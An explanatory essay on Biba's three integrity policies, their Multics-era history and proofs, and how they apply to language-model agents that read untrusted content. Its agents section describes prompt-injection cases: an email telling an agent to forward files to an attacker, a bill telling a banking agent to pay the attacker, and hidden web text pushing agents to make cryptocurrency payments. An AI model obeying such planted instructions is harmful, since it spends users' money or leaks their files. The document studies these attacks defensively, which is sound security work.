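# Biba's strict integrity, low-water-mark and ring policies compared, and which one fits an agent that reads the web

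## What problem do Biba's three policies address?

The Biba model is a set of rules for keeping untrusted data from corrupting trusted data. Kenneth Biba set it out in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a technical report that the MITRE Corporation prepared for the US Air Force. The model has three alternative policies. Under strict integrity, a trusted program may not read untrusted data at all. Under the low-water-mark policy, it may read untrusted data but loses its trusted status by doing so. Under the ring policy, it may read anything and keep its status. Millen (2011), in *Biba Model*, notes that strict integrity became well known as the Biba policy.

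Biba designed the three policies for a very different kind of machine. The choice among them matters again because companies now build agents around language models, and those agents read web pages and emails from strangers before they send messages or spend money.

### A secure Multics

Multics was a time-sharing system that let many people use one large computer at once and share programs and files. In the early 1970s the Air Force's data centre in the Pentagon wanted a single such system to hold information at several levels of classification. According to *B2 Security Evaluation*, Van Vleck's history of Multics security, the problem went to an Air Force major, Roger Schell, in 1972. Schell, Paul Karger and others broke into several commercial operating systems as an exercise, including Multics. Patching the holes one at a time gave no assurance that none remained, so in 1975 Schell began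 Project Guardian, in which Honeywell, MIT and the Air Force tried to reorganise Multics around a security core small enough to verify.

Biba's report, MITRE MTR-3153, was part of that effort. It first came out in 1975, and Revision 1 is dated April 1977. By then the Defense Department had ordered Schell's division to stop its computer security research, and the smaller core never became part of the product. Digital later built Biba's model into VAX/SVS, a high-security system for its own computers. According to Steve Lipner, whom Van Vleck cites, nobody ever used it.

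### Why secrecy labels are not enough

Biba took his idea of integrity from the ordinary use of the word, in which a person of integrity keeps to some standard, whether or not the standard is good. In his MITRE report, a subsystem likewise has integrity when others can rely on it to keep to a clearly stated code of behaviour. Someone outside the system has already judged that behaviour proper, for instance by verifying the program. The integrity policy is meant only to stop anyone from corrupting the subsystem afterwards. If that judgement was wrong, the policy will protect a bad program as well as it would a good one. Biba also aimed his policies at malice, and conceded that the mandatory ones do little against accidents.

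Earlier military work dealt with secrecy. In the standard policy, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalised at MITRE, every program and file has a secrecy level. A program may read at or below its own level and write at or above it, so information moves only upward.

The MITRE report applies this scheme to a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs consult the database, so everyone should be able to read it. The military's logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so almost no one should be able to change it. To let everyone read it, an administrator must give it the lowest secrecy level. But programs may write at or above their own level, so every program at the lowest level can then write to the database, while a highly cleared logistics program cannot. Raising the database's level makes things worse, since fewer programs can read it and those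 at the lowest level can still write to it. One version of the secrecy policy lets programs write only at their own level, but every program at the lowest level can still write to a database at that level.

Biba concluded that no single label can meet the requirements of both secrecy and integrity, and that integrity needs its own policy. Young writes in *Modeling Integrity*, a set of University of Texas lecture notes, that secrecy and integrity are independent and need separate sets of labels. A system may enforce either one or both, and if it enforces both, an access has to pass both tests.

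### Subjects, objects and the reference monitor

Biba's policies govern what subjects may do to objects and to each other. A *subject* is an active element that reads, changes or calls things, such as a running process or, today, an agent's running conversation. An *object* is a passive store of information, such as a file, a web page or an account record, and is never also a subject.

There are three kinds of access. To *observe* an object is to read it, which Biba defined as testing information in a way that affects the subject's resulting state. To *modify* an object is to change it so that a later observation would leave the observer in a different state. To *invoke* another subject is to request a service from it. Biba treated invocation as a special case of modification because a call changes what the called subject does next.

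The MITRE report counts running a program as observation, not as a fourth kind of access, because a subject running a program reads its instructions from the object that holds them. One of Biba's examples is a library routine that finds the best route, which every user should be free to run. If a saboteur alters the routine, a critical logistics program that runs it will misbehave with all its own privileges. A rule about what trusted subjects may read covers this case, since running the routine is a form of reading it.

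Invocation is a one-way signal, and the caller usually doesn't learn whether the operation succeeded. An ordinary subroutine call, in which the caller waits for an answer, therefore takes two invocations, one to start the work and one to return control, so each subject needs the right to invoke the other. All three policies let a subject invoke only subjects at or below its own integrity level, so a call with a return works only between subjects at the same level.

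The *reference monitor* is the component that decides whether to allow each access. The idea comes from a 1972 planning study for the Air Force. The monitor must check every access, unauthorised parties must not be able to alter it, and its designers must be able to prove that it enforces the policy. A kernel is an implementation of a reference monitor in hardware and software. Strict integrity, low-water-mark and ring are three different policies that the same monitor could enforce.

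### Integrity levels

An *integrity level* is a label for how far a subject or object is trusted, with higher levels meaning more trust. In the MITRE report, a level has two parts, a class and a set of compartments. The three classes, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, have the same names as secrecy classes, but they rank the harm that unauthorised modification could do to national security as damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. The transport database could be TOP SECRET for integrity and still be open to every reader. Compartments mark functional areas, such as logistics or budget control.

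Take just those two compartments. A level may include neither, either one or both, which gives four possible sets, and with three classes there are twelve levels. One level is at or below another when its class is no higher and the other level includes all of its compartments. Not every pair can be ranked this way. Consider

A = (TOP SECRET, {logistics})

B = (SECRET, {logistics, budget control})

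A has the higher class, but B has a compartment that A lacks. Neither is at or below the other, so the levels are only partially ordered.

Any two levels do have a *greatest lower bound*, the highest level that is at or below both. To find it, take the lower of the two classes and keep the compartments that both levels share:

min(A, B) = (SECRET, {logistics})

The greatest lower bound of A and B is (SECRET, {logistics}), because any level below both must have a class no higher than SECRET and cannot include budget control. The low-water-mark policy uses this bound when a subject reads an object. A subject at level A that reads an object at level B drops to (SECRET, {logistics}), so it loses its place in the top class and gains no authority over budgets. Any two levels also have a least upper bound, so the levels form a lattice.

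People outside the system assign the integrity levels. An object's level reflects the harm that sabotaging it could cause. A subject's level depends on how far its user is trusted, and should be no higher than its task requires. Biba acknowledged that his guarantees hold only as far as people assign these levels properly.

### Direct and indirect modification

Biba used *sabotage* to mean any modification that the original verification had not allowed for, and he sorted threats by where they come from and how they work. Internal threats arise inside the subsystem, for example when badly initialised pointers make a program overwrite its own code. He left those to program verification. The three policies address external threats, which come from outside the subsystem.

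A direct threat is like an attacker with a knife. In a computer, it is one subsystem overwriting another's code or data, and a monitor needs information only about the subject making the change and the object being changed to stop it. An indirect threat is like poison hidden in food, which the victim eats without the poisoner ever touching them. The computing equivalent is a Trojan horse, in which the attacker supplies bad data or a malicious subroutine and a trusted subject does the damage by using it. Keeping known assailants away from the victim protects against the knife, but the MITRE report adds that protecting against poison also requires making sure nobody hires them as cooks. For indirect threats, the monitor therefore has to take account of where information originally came from and what route it took.

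Biba's name for such a route is an *information transfer path*. It consists of objects o₁, …, oₙ₊₁ and subjects s₁, …, sₙ such that, for every i from 1 to n,

sᵢ observes oᵢ, and sᵢ modifies oᵢ₊₁.

Suppose a maintenance program (s₁) reads a file from an outside contractor (o₁) and then updates the shared routing routine (o₂). A logistics program (s₂) runs that routine, which counts as observing it, and writes new entries into the transport database (o₃). This creates a path from the contractor's file to the database, even though the contractor had no access to the database. To rule out indirect sabotage, a policy has to ensure that no such path ends at a higher integrity level than it started from.

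The definition considers only accesses, so the path would exist even if the maintenance program read the contractor's file and made no use of it. This is cautious, and it means the monitor doesn't have to work out what a program did with the information it read.

### Agents and prompt injection

A language model takes in text and produces text. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with access to tools. At each step, the surrounding software gives the model its *context*, all the text it will use to choose what to do next. The context includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps. The model may respond with a tool call, such as a request to fetch a page or send a payment. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band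 Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that an agent may be able to query a database, send mail and move money, and that it also reads text it does not control, such as a support ticket or the email it has to summarise.

*Prompt injection* exploits that combination. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines it as a third party misleading the model by putting malicious instructions into the conversation context. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of an inbox in which one email contains an order to forward all files to an attacker. The user's request and the attacker's order reach the model in the same context. Such attacks also occur outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had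 found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions found in data, or mark the data so that it stands out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is sceptical of how far this can go. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes such measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently has none. Biba's decision to treat execution as observation therefore matters more for a language model than it did on Multics. A Multics process read many files as data and ran only some of them as programs, whereas any text that a language model reads may act as an instruction. The model will often ignore an injected command, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

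Prompt injection is an indirect threat in Biba's terms. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the material agents handle. A user's banking agent reads a bill that contains an instruction to also pay the attacker a fixed sum. The bill is o₁, the agent's running conversation is s₁ and the account record is o₂. The attacker has no access to the account and relies on the agent's access instead.

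Security researchers also use "direct" and "indirect" to describe where an injection enters. For Narisetty and colleagues, a direct injection arrives in the user's own message and an indirect one in content that the agent picks up while working. Both kinds are indirect in Biba's sense, which depends on who makes the final change, because the agent carries out the harmful act. The planted text does not have to contain a command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* also covers adversarial content that only biases the agent's reasoning, as when a paper submitted for review sways the agent evaluating it. Biba had listed false data among the external threats.

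A monitor that checked only the last step of the banking attack would have no reason to refuse it, since the agent's job is to pay bills. The reason to refuse is in the previous access, when the agent read a document that an outsider had written. Yet the agent has to read a bill to pay it, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) rejects a complete ban on influence from untrusted content because a useful agent has to let such content affect what it does.

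## What does strict integrity forbid, and what does it guarantee?

Strict integrity keeps integrity levels fixed and forbids any subject from reading anything less trusted than itself. Under this policy, Biba could prove that data never travels from a less trusted object to a more trusted one, however many reads and writes lie between them.

### The three axioms

Let il(x) be the integrity level of x, and let ≤ mean "at or below" in the partial order of levels. Biba's MITRE report defines strict integrity by three axioms:

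- A3.6: if s observes o, then il(s) ≤ il(o).
- A3.7: if s modifies o, then il(o) ≤ il(s).
- A3.8: if s₁ invokes s₂, then il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

A subject may read only what is at least as trusted as itself, and may change or call only what is no more trusted than itself. Leaving compartments aside, a program at SECRET can read a TOP SECRET file but not change it, and can change a CONFIDENTIAL file but not read it. It can both read and change only SECRET files. Editing usually requires both, so in practice programs edit files at their own level.

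When two levels cannot be ranked, the axioms rule out every access between them. A subject at (TOP SECRET, {logistics}) can neither read nor change an object at (SECRET, {logistics, budget control}), even though the subject's class is higher. The axioms are only necessary conditions, so the monitor may still refuse an access that satisfies them, for instance because it breaks a secrecy rule.

The modify rule, A3.7, deals with direct sabotage. Biba pointed out that this rule would be enough if every change a trusted subject made were at the explicit direction of a non-malicious program. But people run software written by strangers, so he added A3.6, which lets a subject read only data and code at least as trusted as itself. A3.8 bars a subject from invoking a more trusted one, because an untrusted subject might do damage just by choosing when a trusted one runs.

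### The secrecy rules upside down

With sl(x) for the secrecy level of x, the rules of Bell and LaPadula's policy and Biba's line up as follows.

| Access | Secrecy | Strict integrity |
|---|---|---|
| s observes o | sl(o) ≤ sl(s) | il(s) ≤ il(o) |
| s modifies o | sl(s) ≤ sl(o) | il(o) ≤ il(s) |
| s₁ invokes s₂ | sl(s₁) ≤ sl(s₂) | il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) |

Biba's strict integrity policy reverses the inequalities in Bell-LaPadula's secrecy rules, so "no read up" and "no write down" become "no read down" and "no write up". Anderson, Stajano and Lee report in *Security Policies* that people often call Biba's model "Bell-LaPadula upside down".

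The reversal also swaps what the two main rules do. Under the secrecy policy, the read rule stops a spy from opening a secret file. The write rule stops a Trojan horse, run by someone with clearance, from copying the file to a place where the spy can read it. Under strict integrity, the write rule stops the direct attack and the read rule stops the Trojan horse.

Biba put the symmetry to practical use. MITRE already had a method for verifying that a kernel enforced the secrecy policy, and he wanted to reuse it. He paired the two labels into a single access level, al = (sl, il), and ordered the pairs with the integrity half reversed:

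(sl, il) ≤ (sl′, il′) exactly when sl ≤ sl′ and il′ ≤ il.

A subject s can then observe an object o only if al(o) ≤ al(s), and modify it only if al(s) ≤ al(o). These rules have the same form as the secrecy rules alone, so the same method could verify both policies at once.

Secrecy and integrity still need separate labels. Anderson and colleagues observe that if a system used one label for both, information could pass only between items at the same level. They also describe a less restrictive arrangement in which high integrity goes with low secrecy, as with system software, which has to be very trustworthy but is hardly secret. Both policies then let information flow in the same direction.

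### Why untrusted data cannot climb

Theorem T3.2 concerns the information transfer paths defined earlier. If such a path leads from o₁ to oₙ₊₁, then under strict integrity il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁). The proof takes five steps:

1. By the definition of a path, sᵢ observes oᵢ and sᵢ modifies oᵢ₊₁, for every i from 1 to n.
2. Because sᵢ observes oᵢ, A3.6 gives il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ).
3. Because sᵢ modifies oᵢ₊₁, A3.7 gives il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ).
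4. Joining these, il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ). The relation ≤ is transitive, so il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ).
5. This holds for every i, so il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(oₙ) ≤ … ≤ il(o₁), and by transitivity il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

If the contractor's file is CONFIDENTIAL and the transport database is TOP SECRET, the theorem rules out the earlier path from the file, through the routing routine, to the database. The axioms show where the path breaks. If the routine is above CONFIDENTIAL, the maintenance program must also be above CONFIDENTIAL to update it, so the program cannot read the contractor's file. If the routine is CONFIDENTIAL, the maintenance program can update it, but the logistics program must be TOP SECRET to write to the database and therefore cannot run the routine.

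The definition of a path leaves out invocation, but A3.8 extends the result to cover it. If s₁ reads o₁ and then calls s₂, which writes to o₂, the three axioms give il(o₂) ≤ il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) ≤ il(o₁). The proof doesn't depend on the order of the accesses, since no level changes between them.

### What the theorem takes for granted

T3.2 is about labels, which people outside the system choose. If an administrator marks the contractor's file TOP SECRET by mistake, every trusted program may read it and the theorem still holds. If the administrator mistakenly gives an accurate file a low label, the system becomes less useful, because trusted programs cannot read that file any more than they could a forged one.

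The labels also must not change. Suppose someone raises the contractor's file from CONFIDENTIAL to TOP SECRET after the contractor has written it and before the maintenance program reads it. Each access satisfies the axioms when it happens, yet the contractor's data reaches the maintenance program. Anderson and colleagues note that Biba's model therefore needs a *tranquility* property, a restriction on changing labels, just as the secrecy model does.

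Even with perfect labels, a program at the right level can do harm by accident. A TOP SECRET logistics program that miscalculates a distance and writes it to the TOP SECRET database breaks no axiom. Young (2020) notes in *Policies and Channels II* that a program can damage integrity without any contact with the outside world, by computing incorrectly. Biba alludes in a footnote to the monkey that types *Hamlet* if it lives long enough, since a sufficiently privileged program with an error in it will sometimes make an improper change. He thought only finer controls, specific to each application and backed by program verification, could help. An integrity level covers everything a program does at or below that level, so it is too coarse to separate a correct entry from an incorrect one.

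### Strict integrity on Multics

Biba worked out on paper what the axioms would mean for users' programs on the planned secure Multics. Each process has a single integrity level. A *segment* is the Multics equivalent of a file, and a *socket* is a channel between a process and an input or output device. The rules for a process p are:

| Operation | Kind of access | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Create, delete or wake process p′ | invoke | il(p′) ≤ il(p) |
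| Send over socket k | modify | il(k) ≤ il(p) |
| Receive over socket k | observe | il(p) ≤ il(k) |
| Read or execute segment g | observe | il(p) ≤ il(g) |
| Write or append to segment g | modify | il(g) ≤ il(p) |
| Search directory d or read its status | observe | il(p) ≤ il(d) |

A process can start only processes that are no more trusted than itself, so it cannot gain trust by creating a helper. A trusted process can send data to a less trusted device but cannot read the reply, so two-way communication requires a socket at exactly the same level as the process.

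Message segments, which work like shared mailboxes, needed more care because senders at different levels may use the same one. Biba gave each message its own level. A process p may put message m into message segment ms, in directory d, when

il(m) ≤ il(p) and il(ms) ≤ il(m) ≤ il(d).

The sender cannot give a message a higher integrity level than its own, and the message's level must lie between the levels of the segment and the directory. A process may take a message out only if the message's level is at least as high as its own (il(p) ≤ il(m)). A trusted process can therefore collect messages from trusted senders and leave the others in the mailbox, which would be impossible if the whole mailbox had one label.

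A file's full name on Multics lists every directory on the path from the root. Someone who can change one of those directories can make a familiar name lead to a different part of the tree without touching the file itself. Biba counted this as sabotage, so he required everything in a directory to be at or below the directory's own level. Levels therefore never rise from the root to the leaves. In his example, a TOP SECRET root directory contains three applications, one at each class, and the CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET applications cannot interfere with the TOP SECRET one.

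Secrecy levels, unlike integrity levels, must never fall from the root to the leaves. Deeper files may therefore be both more secret and less trusted, and a process with fixed levels may be unable to read part of the tree because the files there are too secret or not trusted enough.

### What the policy costs

Biba acknowledged that strict integrity makes many objects unreadable to a given subject. But a refused read does not lower the subject's level, so the subject can carry on with other work.

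Strict integrity causes little inconvenience where information naturally flows one way. Anderson and colleagues cite an electricity company whose dispatching and metering systems send data to the billing system but receive none from it. They find similar arrangements in banks, railways and hospitals, often built by people who had never heard of Biba. A heart monitor can keep its calibration data where ordinary users can read it but not alter it.

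Much other work needs information to move to a higher integrity level. If the contractor's file correctly reports a collapsed bridge, the transport database should include that report, but no sequence of permitted accesses can put it there. Software development has the same difficulty, as in a scheme by Steve Lipner, described by Young, that combined secrecy and integrity labels for a commercial data centre. Programmers write and test code in a development area, and after approval the code moves into production, where it has a higher integrity class and a different compartment. Neither Bell and LaPadula's rules nor Biba's allow that relabelling, so Lipner gave the system controllers a special permission outside both sets of rules.

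In an agent, A3.6 would stop a conversation trusted to make payments from reading any untrusted web page, so the page's text could never enter that conversation's context.

### The objection from Boebert and Kain

W. E. Boebert and R. Y. Kain argued in *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies* (1985; reprinted in Katzke and Ruthberg's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, 1989) that exceptions like Lipner's special permission are unavoidable in the most basic parts of a secure system, though his could be a harmless addition for a rare event. They were designing the Secure Ada Target, a computer meant to exceed the highest grade in the Defense Department's evaluation scheme. They had built a variant of Biba's policy into early versions and then abandoned it.

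Boebert and Kain's main example is a program that prints a document's classification at the top and bottom of every page. An ordinary user program, possibly hostile, produces unlabelled data. A labeller adds the markings, and an output module sends the labelled data to the printer. Boebert and Kain call this an *assured pipeline*, because data must pass through a particular subsystem before reaching its destination. Nothing may bypass the labeller, nothing may alter the markings afterwards, and the markings must be correct. Engineers can show that the markings are correct by examining the labeller, but the other two requirements depend on the access policy of the whole system.

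There are three ways to assign integrity levels to labelled and unlabelled data. If both have the same level, the policy treats them identically, and a hostile program can alter the markings before printing. If labelled data has the lower level, the program can still alter it, because A3.7 lets subjects write down. The remaining option is to give labelled data the higher level, but then the labeller has to read low and write high, which strict integrity forbids.

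The designers must therefore exempt the labeller from the rules. An exempt subject is usually called a *trusted subject*, though a subject can have a very high integrity level without being exempt from any rules. Justifying an exemption takes a lot of work. Someone has to state the policy's purpose, verify that every program the exempt subject could run respects it, and verify the mechanism that decides which programs that subject can run. Boebert and Kain concluded that a policy is "an excellent definition of the word 'impractical'" if it either fails to protect the pipeline or needs an exception at each step.

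"At each step" is an overstatement. If the printer and the output module have the same level as labelled data, the output module can read its input and drive the printer within the rules, and A3.6 prevents it from reading unlabelled data. Only the labeller needs an exemption. The objection still holds, though, because the labeller is the reason for having the pipeline.

Boebert and Kain also thought the symmetry with secrecy was misleading. The secrecy rules protect information even if every program is hostile, because they constrain a program according to the context in which it runs. An integrity policy cannot guarantee this, because a hostile program could wait until a highly trusted subject ran it and then do damage. Strict integrity prevents this only by giving programs their own levels and treating execution as observation, so it depends on someone having judged each program correctly.

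Their alternative, *type enforcement*, has no hierarchy. Each program runs in a domain, each object has a type, and a table lists what each domain may do to each type. For the printing pipeline the table is:

| Domain | Unlabelled data | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| User | observe, modify | nothing |
| Labeller | observe | observe, modify |
| Output | nothing | observe |

There is no general rule, so no entry is an exception. Another table controls which domain may call which, so that user programs can start the labeller but cannot call the output module directly. Boebert and Kain also showed that such tables can reproduce strict integrity.

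### What a defender can answer

Katzke and Ruthberg also printed two defences of Biba's approach. Theodore Lee, of Trusted Information Systems, conceded the objection for a system that has only ranked integrity classes, but argued that compartments and limited exemptions could handle the pipeline. Lee gave each subject two sets of compartments, one for what it may read and one for what it may change. An ordinary subject has the same set for both. In the printing example, the user program reads and changes U (unlabelled), the labeller reads U and changes L (labelled), and the output module reads L and changes P (the printer).

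These assignments give the same permissions as Boebert and Kain's table. The labeller can turn unlabelled data into labelled data, but its exemption does not let it write to the printer or anything else outside its sets. Lee's model still uses two exempt subjects to protect one printer. He also admitted that his model had no equivalent of the table that controls calls between domains.

William Shockley, of Gemini Computers, defended Biba with a design for business systems in which only certified programs may change protected records. Every program that carries out an ordinary transaction is an exempt subject, within limits. He called this "probably the most disconcerting notion advanced in this paper" and argued that certification justified the trust. He also granted that some combination of levels and exemptions was almost certain to work, since exempt subjects can supply whatever the levels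 do not. His success is therefore weak evidence of how much the levels contribute. Anderson and colleagues make a similar complaint about secrecy systems, where the exempt code often has to solve the hardest part of the problem.

A weaker form of Biba's theorem still holds with the exemptions. T3.2 still applies to any path made up only of ordinary subjects, so a path that rises in level must pass through at least one exempt subject. The designers then know which programs they have to verify. How much this helps depends on whether the list of exempt programs is short and the programs are simple enough to check.

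Shockley added *program integrity*, a safeguard that Roger Schell and L. J. Shirley had proposed in 1981. An exempt subject may read data below the level at which it writes, but it may execute only programs at or above that level. This lets a certified program examine a contractor's file without risk of running code from it. The safeguard works only on a machine that can separate reading data from executing it, which a language model cannot do.

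## What happens to a subject that reads untrusted data under the low-water-mark policy?

The low-water-mark policy lets a subject read any object, including the less trusted ones that strict integrity forbids. The subject's integrity level then falls to the greatest lower bound of its old level and the object's, which is called a *demotion*. A TOP SECRET program that reads a CONFIDENTIAL file becomes a CONFIDENTIAL program, and an agent's conversation would be demoted in the same way after reading an untrusted web page. Afterwards, the subject can change and call only what its new level allows.

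### The high-water mark in ADEPT-50

Biba adapted the idea from a secrecy system. In 1969 Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described software that let several users share an IBM 360 computer holding classified files. Each user's session, or *job*, had a clearance, which was the lower of the user's clearance and the terminal's. The system also kept a running record of how secret the job's files had been. When the job opened its e-th file, f, the system updated the record's classification A and its set of compartments C:

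A(e) = max(A(e − 1), A(f))

C(e) = C(e − 1) ∪ C(f)

If a job opened a SECRET file with no compartments and then a CONFIDENTIAL file in the CRYPTO compartment, its record was SECRET with {CRYPTO}. The designers called this record the high-water mark, after the bathtub ring that shows how high the water has been.

ADEPT-50 used the mark to label new files. Most new files are made from old ones, so a new file received the combined classification of everything the job had opened. Weissman reported that these labels were rarely too low but tended to be too high for files created late in a job.

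The mark did not restrict the job itself. A job could write to any existing file that its clearance and the file's list of users allowed, and the file kept its old label. A Trojan horse in a cleared user's job could therefore read a SECRET file and copy it into an UNCLASSIFIED one. In a footnote to the MITRE report, Biba accepted this criticism and said his own interpretation would refuse the write. For integrity he reversed the mark, so that a subject keeps the lowest class it has encountered instead of the highest, and the intersection of the compartments instead of their union.

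### The three axioms

Here il(s) is the subject's level at the moment of an access, and il′(s) is its level immediately afterwards.

- A3.1: if s observes o, then il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)).
- A3.2: if s modifies o, then il(o) ≤ il(s).
- A3.3: if s₁ invokes s₂, then il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

The rules for modification and invocation are the same as strict integrity's, but they apply to the subject's current level, which may have fallen since the subject started. Reading a more trusted object leaves the subject's level unchanged, so the level can fall but never rise. Objects keep their levels.

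In Biba's example of the policy, subject S1 and object O1 start at TOP SECRET, and object O2 is SECRET. At first S1 can modify both objects. Once S1 observes O2, its level drops to SECRET, and it can still read O1 but no longer modify it.

In a longer run, a logistics program starts at the same level as the transport database and also uses a cost forecast and the contractor's file. In the table, TS, S and C stand for the three classes, L for logistics and B for budget control.

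| Step | Access | Object's level | Outcome | Program's level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | modify transport database | (TS, {L}) | allowed | (TS, {L}) |
| 2 | observe cost forecast | (S, {L, B}) | allowed | (S, {L}) |
| 3 | modify transport database | (TS, {L}) | refused | (S, {L}) |
| 4 | modify cost forecast | (S, {L, B}) | refused | (S, {L}) |
| 5 | observe contractor's file | (C, {L}) | allowed | (C, {L}) |
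| 6 | observe transport database | (TS, {L}) | allowed | (C, {L}) |

At step 2 the program's level and the forecast's cannot be ranked against each other, so the program drops to a level below both and can then change neither the database nor the forecast. Reading trusted data afterwards, at step 6, doesn't raise its level again.

### Theorem T3.1

Biba proved the same result for this policy as for strict integrity. If an information transfer path leads from o₁ to oₙ₊₁, then il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁). With the intermediate steps written out, the proof runs as follows:

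1. On the path, sᵢ observes oᵢ. By A3.1, its level immediately afterwards is min(il(sᵢ), il(oᵢ)), which is at or below il(oᵢ).
2. The level of sᵢ never rises, so it is still at or below il(oᵢ) when sᵢ later modifies oᵢ₊₁.
3. That modification succeeds, so by A3.2, il(oᵢ₊₁) is at or below the level of sᵢ at that moment.
4. Joining these, il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ) for every i. Objects' levels do not change, so the result follows as it did for strict integrity.

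The low-water-mark policy blocks the path from the contractor's file to the transport database at a different access. The maintenance program can read the contractor's file, but it then drops to CONFIDENTIAL and can no longer update a routing routine above that level. If the routine is itself CONFIDENTIAL, the update succeeds, and the logistics program drops to CONFIDENTIAL when it runs the routine.

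The proof needs two assumptions that the proof for strict integrity did not. One is that each subject on the path observes before it modifies. Suppose a TOP SECRET program updates the transport database on Monday and reads the contractor's CONFIDENTIAL file on Tuesday. The axioms allow both accesses, and they form a path from the file to the database because the definition of a path does not mention time. Without the assumption about order, this path would make T3.1 false, since the database has a higher level than the file. The exception is harmless because Monday's entry cannot contain anything that the program first read on Tuesday.

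Biba also assumed that accesses are indivisible and that an access to an object waits until any earlier access to it has finished. Otherwise a program could start writing to the database at TOP SECRET, read the contractor's file halfway through the write, and put the contractor's data into the second half. The monitor would have approved the write at a level the program no longer had. For the same reason, the monitor has to deliver the data and lower the level in one step. If the level fell later, the program could write to the database in between.

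### Files opened before a demotion

In operating systems, a program usually opens a file once and receives a handle, which it then uses for many reads and writes. ADEPT-50 checked a job's permissions only when the job opened a file, because the overhead was then insignificant compared with that of the reads and writes that followed. If levels are fixed, one check is enough because a later check would have the same result.

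Because a subject's level can fall, checking access only when a file is opened is not enough. A program can open the transport database for writing at TOP SECRET, read the contractor's file, drop to CONFIDENTIAL and then write through the handle it already holds. For T3.1 to apply, the monitor must either check every write against the program's current level or revoke the handle when the program is demoted. Open connections need the same treatment, because sending data over a socket counts as modifying it. ADEPT-50 had faced a related problem with labels, since a job could create a file and then read more highly classified files before closing it. The system therefore recomputed the new file's classification when the job closed it.

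Fraser (2001) described in *LOMAC* a Linux module that tests each write call, so a demoted process cannot write to a trusted file even if it opened the file earlier. A process could still avoid the test by mapping a file into memory and changing it there without a system call. Fraser proposed revoking such mappings when a process is demoted. FreeBSD has included a version of the module since release 5.0, according to *MAC_LOMAC(4)* (2012). FreeBSD has a setting for revoking mappings, but a comment in the source of *mac.4* describes support for the setting as poor.

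### How a subject locks itself out

Biba wrote that the policy "has rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. His first complaint was that the set of objects a subject may modify can change with each observation. The set can only shrink, and how far depends on what the subject reads. This makes it hard to write a general-purpose program that works at any level. For example, a routine that consults a CONFIDENTIAL table of distances does no harm in a CONFIDENTIAL program, but a TOP SECRET program that calls it loses the right to update TOP SECRET files. Since execution counts as observation, just running a less trusted routine has the same effect.

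A subject can also, as Biba put it, inadvertently sabotage its own processing by losing the right to modify objects it needs. Suppose the logistics program has made half of a set of linked changes to the transport database when it reads the contractor's file. The monitor then refuses the other half. No untrusted data has reached the database, but the update is incomplete. Someone without access to the database could cause this deliberately by leaving an untrusted file where the program will read it.

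The invocation rule allows a call with a return only between subjects at the same level. If a TOP SECRET program calls a TOP SECRET helper, and the helper then reads a CONFIDENTIAL file to find the answer, the helper drops to CONFIDENTIAL and A3.3 stops it from returning control to its caller. The helper could leave the answer in a CONFIDENTIAL file, but reading that file would lower the caller to CONFIDENTIAL too.

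Biba's last complaint was that a demoted subject can regain its level only through reinitialisation, which means starting again from its original state. Its old level cannot be restored without a restart, because the subject may still hold what it read, and because step 2 of the proof depends on levels never rising. A subject that has dropped to CONFIDENTIAL can write notes for its successor only at or below that level, so a fresh TOP SECRET subject that read them would drop as well. A demoted subject also cannot start a more trusted one, since creating a process counts as invoking it. Another subject that has kept its level must therefore do the restarting, and the same would be true for an agent.

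How much a subject loses depends on the order in which it works. After observing any set of objects, its level is the greatest lower bound of its starting level and all of theirs, whatever the order of the reads. The writes are different. Suppose a TOP SECRET program has three tasks, which are to update the transport database, update a SECRET route plan and read the contractor's CONFIDENTIAL file. The order of the tasks decides which updates succeed:

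| Order | Database (TS) | Route plan (S) | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| database, plan, contractor's file | succeeds | succeeds | C |
| database, contractor's file, plan | succeeds | refused | C |
| contractor's file, database, plan | refused | refused | C |

A careful programmer would put trusted writes before untrusted reads, which works when the content of the write doesn't depend on the untrusted data. Reordering doesn't help with the contractor's report of a collapsed bridge, because the program has to read the report before recording it. If a program reads messages as they arrive, their timing determines the order, so the same program may succeed one day and fail the next.

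In *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014) call this problem *self-revocation*, but they still consider changeable levels more usable than fixed ones. Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* describes their group's software, which stops a process from opening a less trusted file if the resulting demotion would later cause a write to fail. Most programs can cope with being unable to open a file, but few are written to handle losing the use of one they already have open. The drawback is that a process in the middle of trusted work is back under something like strict integrity.

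LOMAC gives some idea of how serious Biba's complaints are in ordinary use. It has only two levels, high for critical system files and low for users' files and the network. The boundary roughly follows the existing Unix division between the administrator's files and everyone else's. Most demoted processes therefore lose little, because Unix would have stopped them from changing system files anyway. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on the workstation of his laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to tell him, and the scientist didn't notice for 11 days. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because he was using the machine only lightly.

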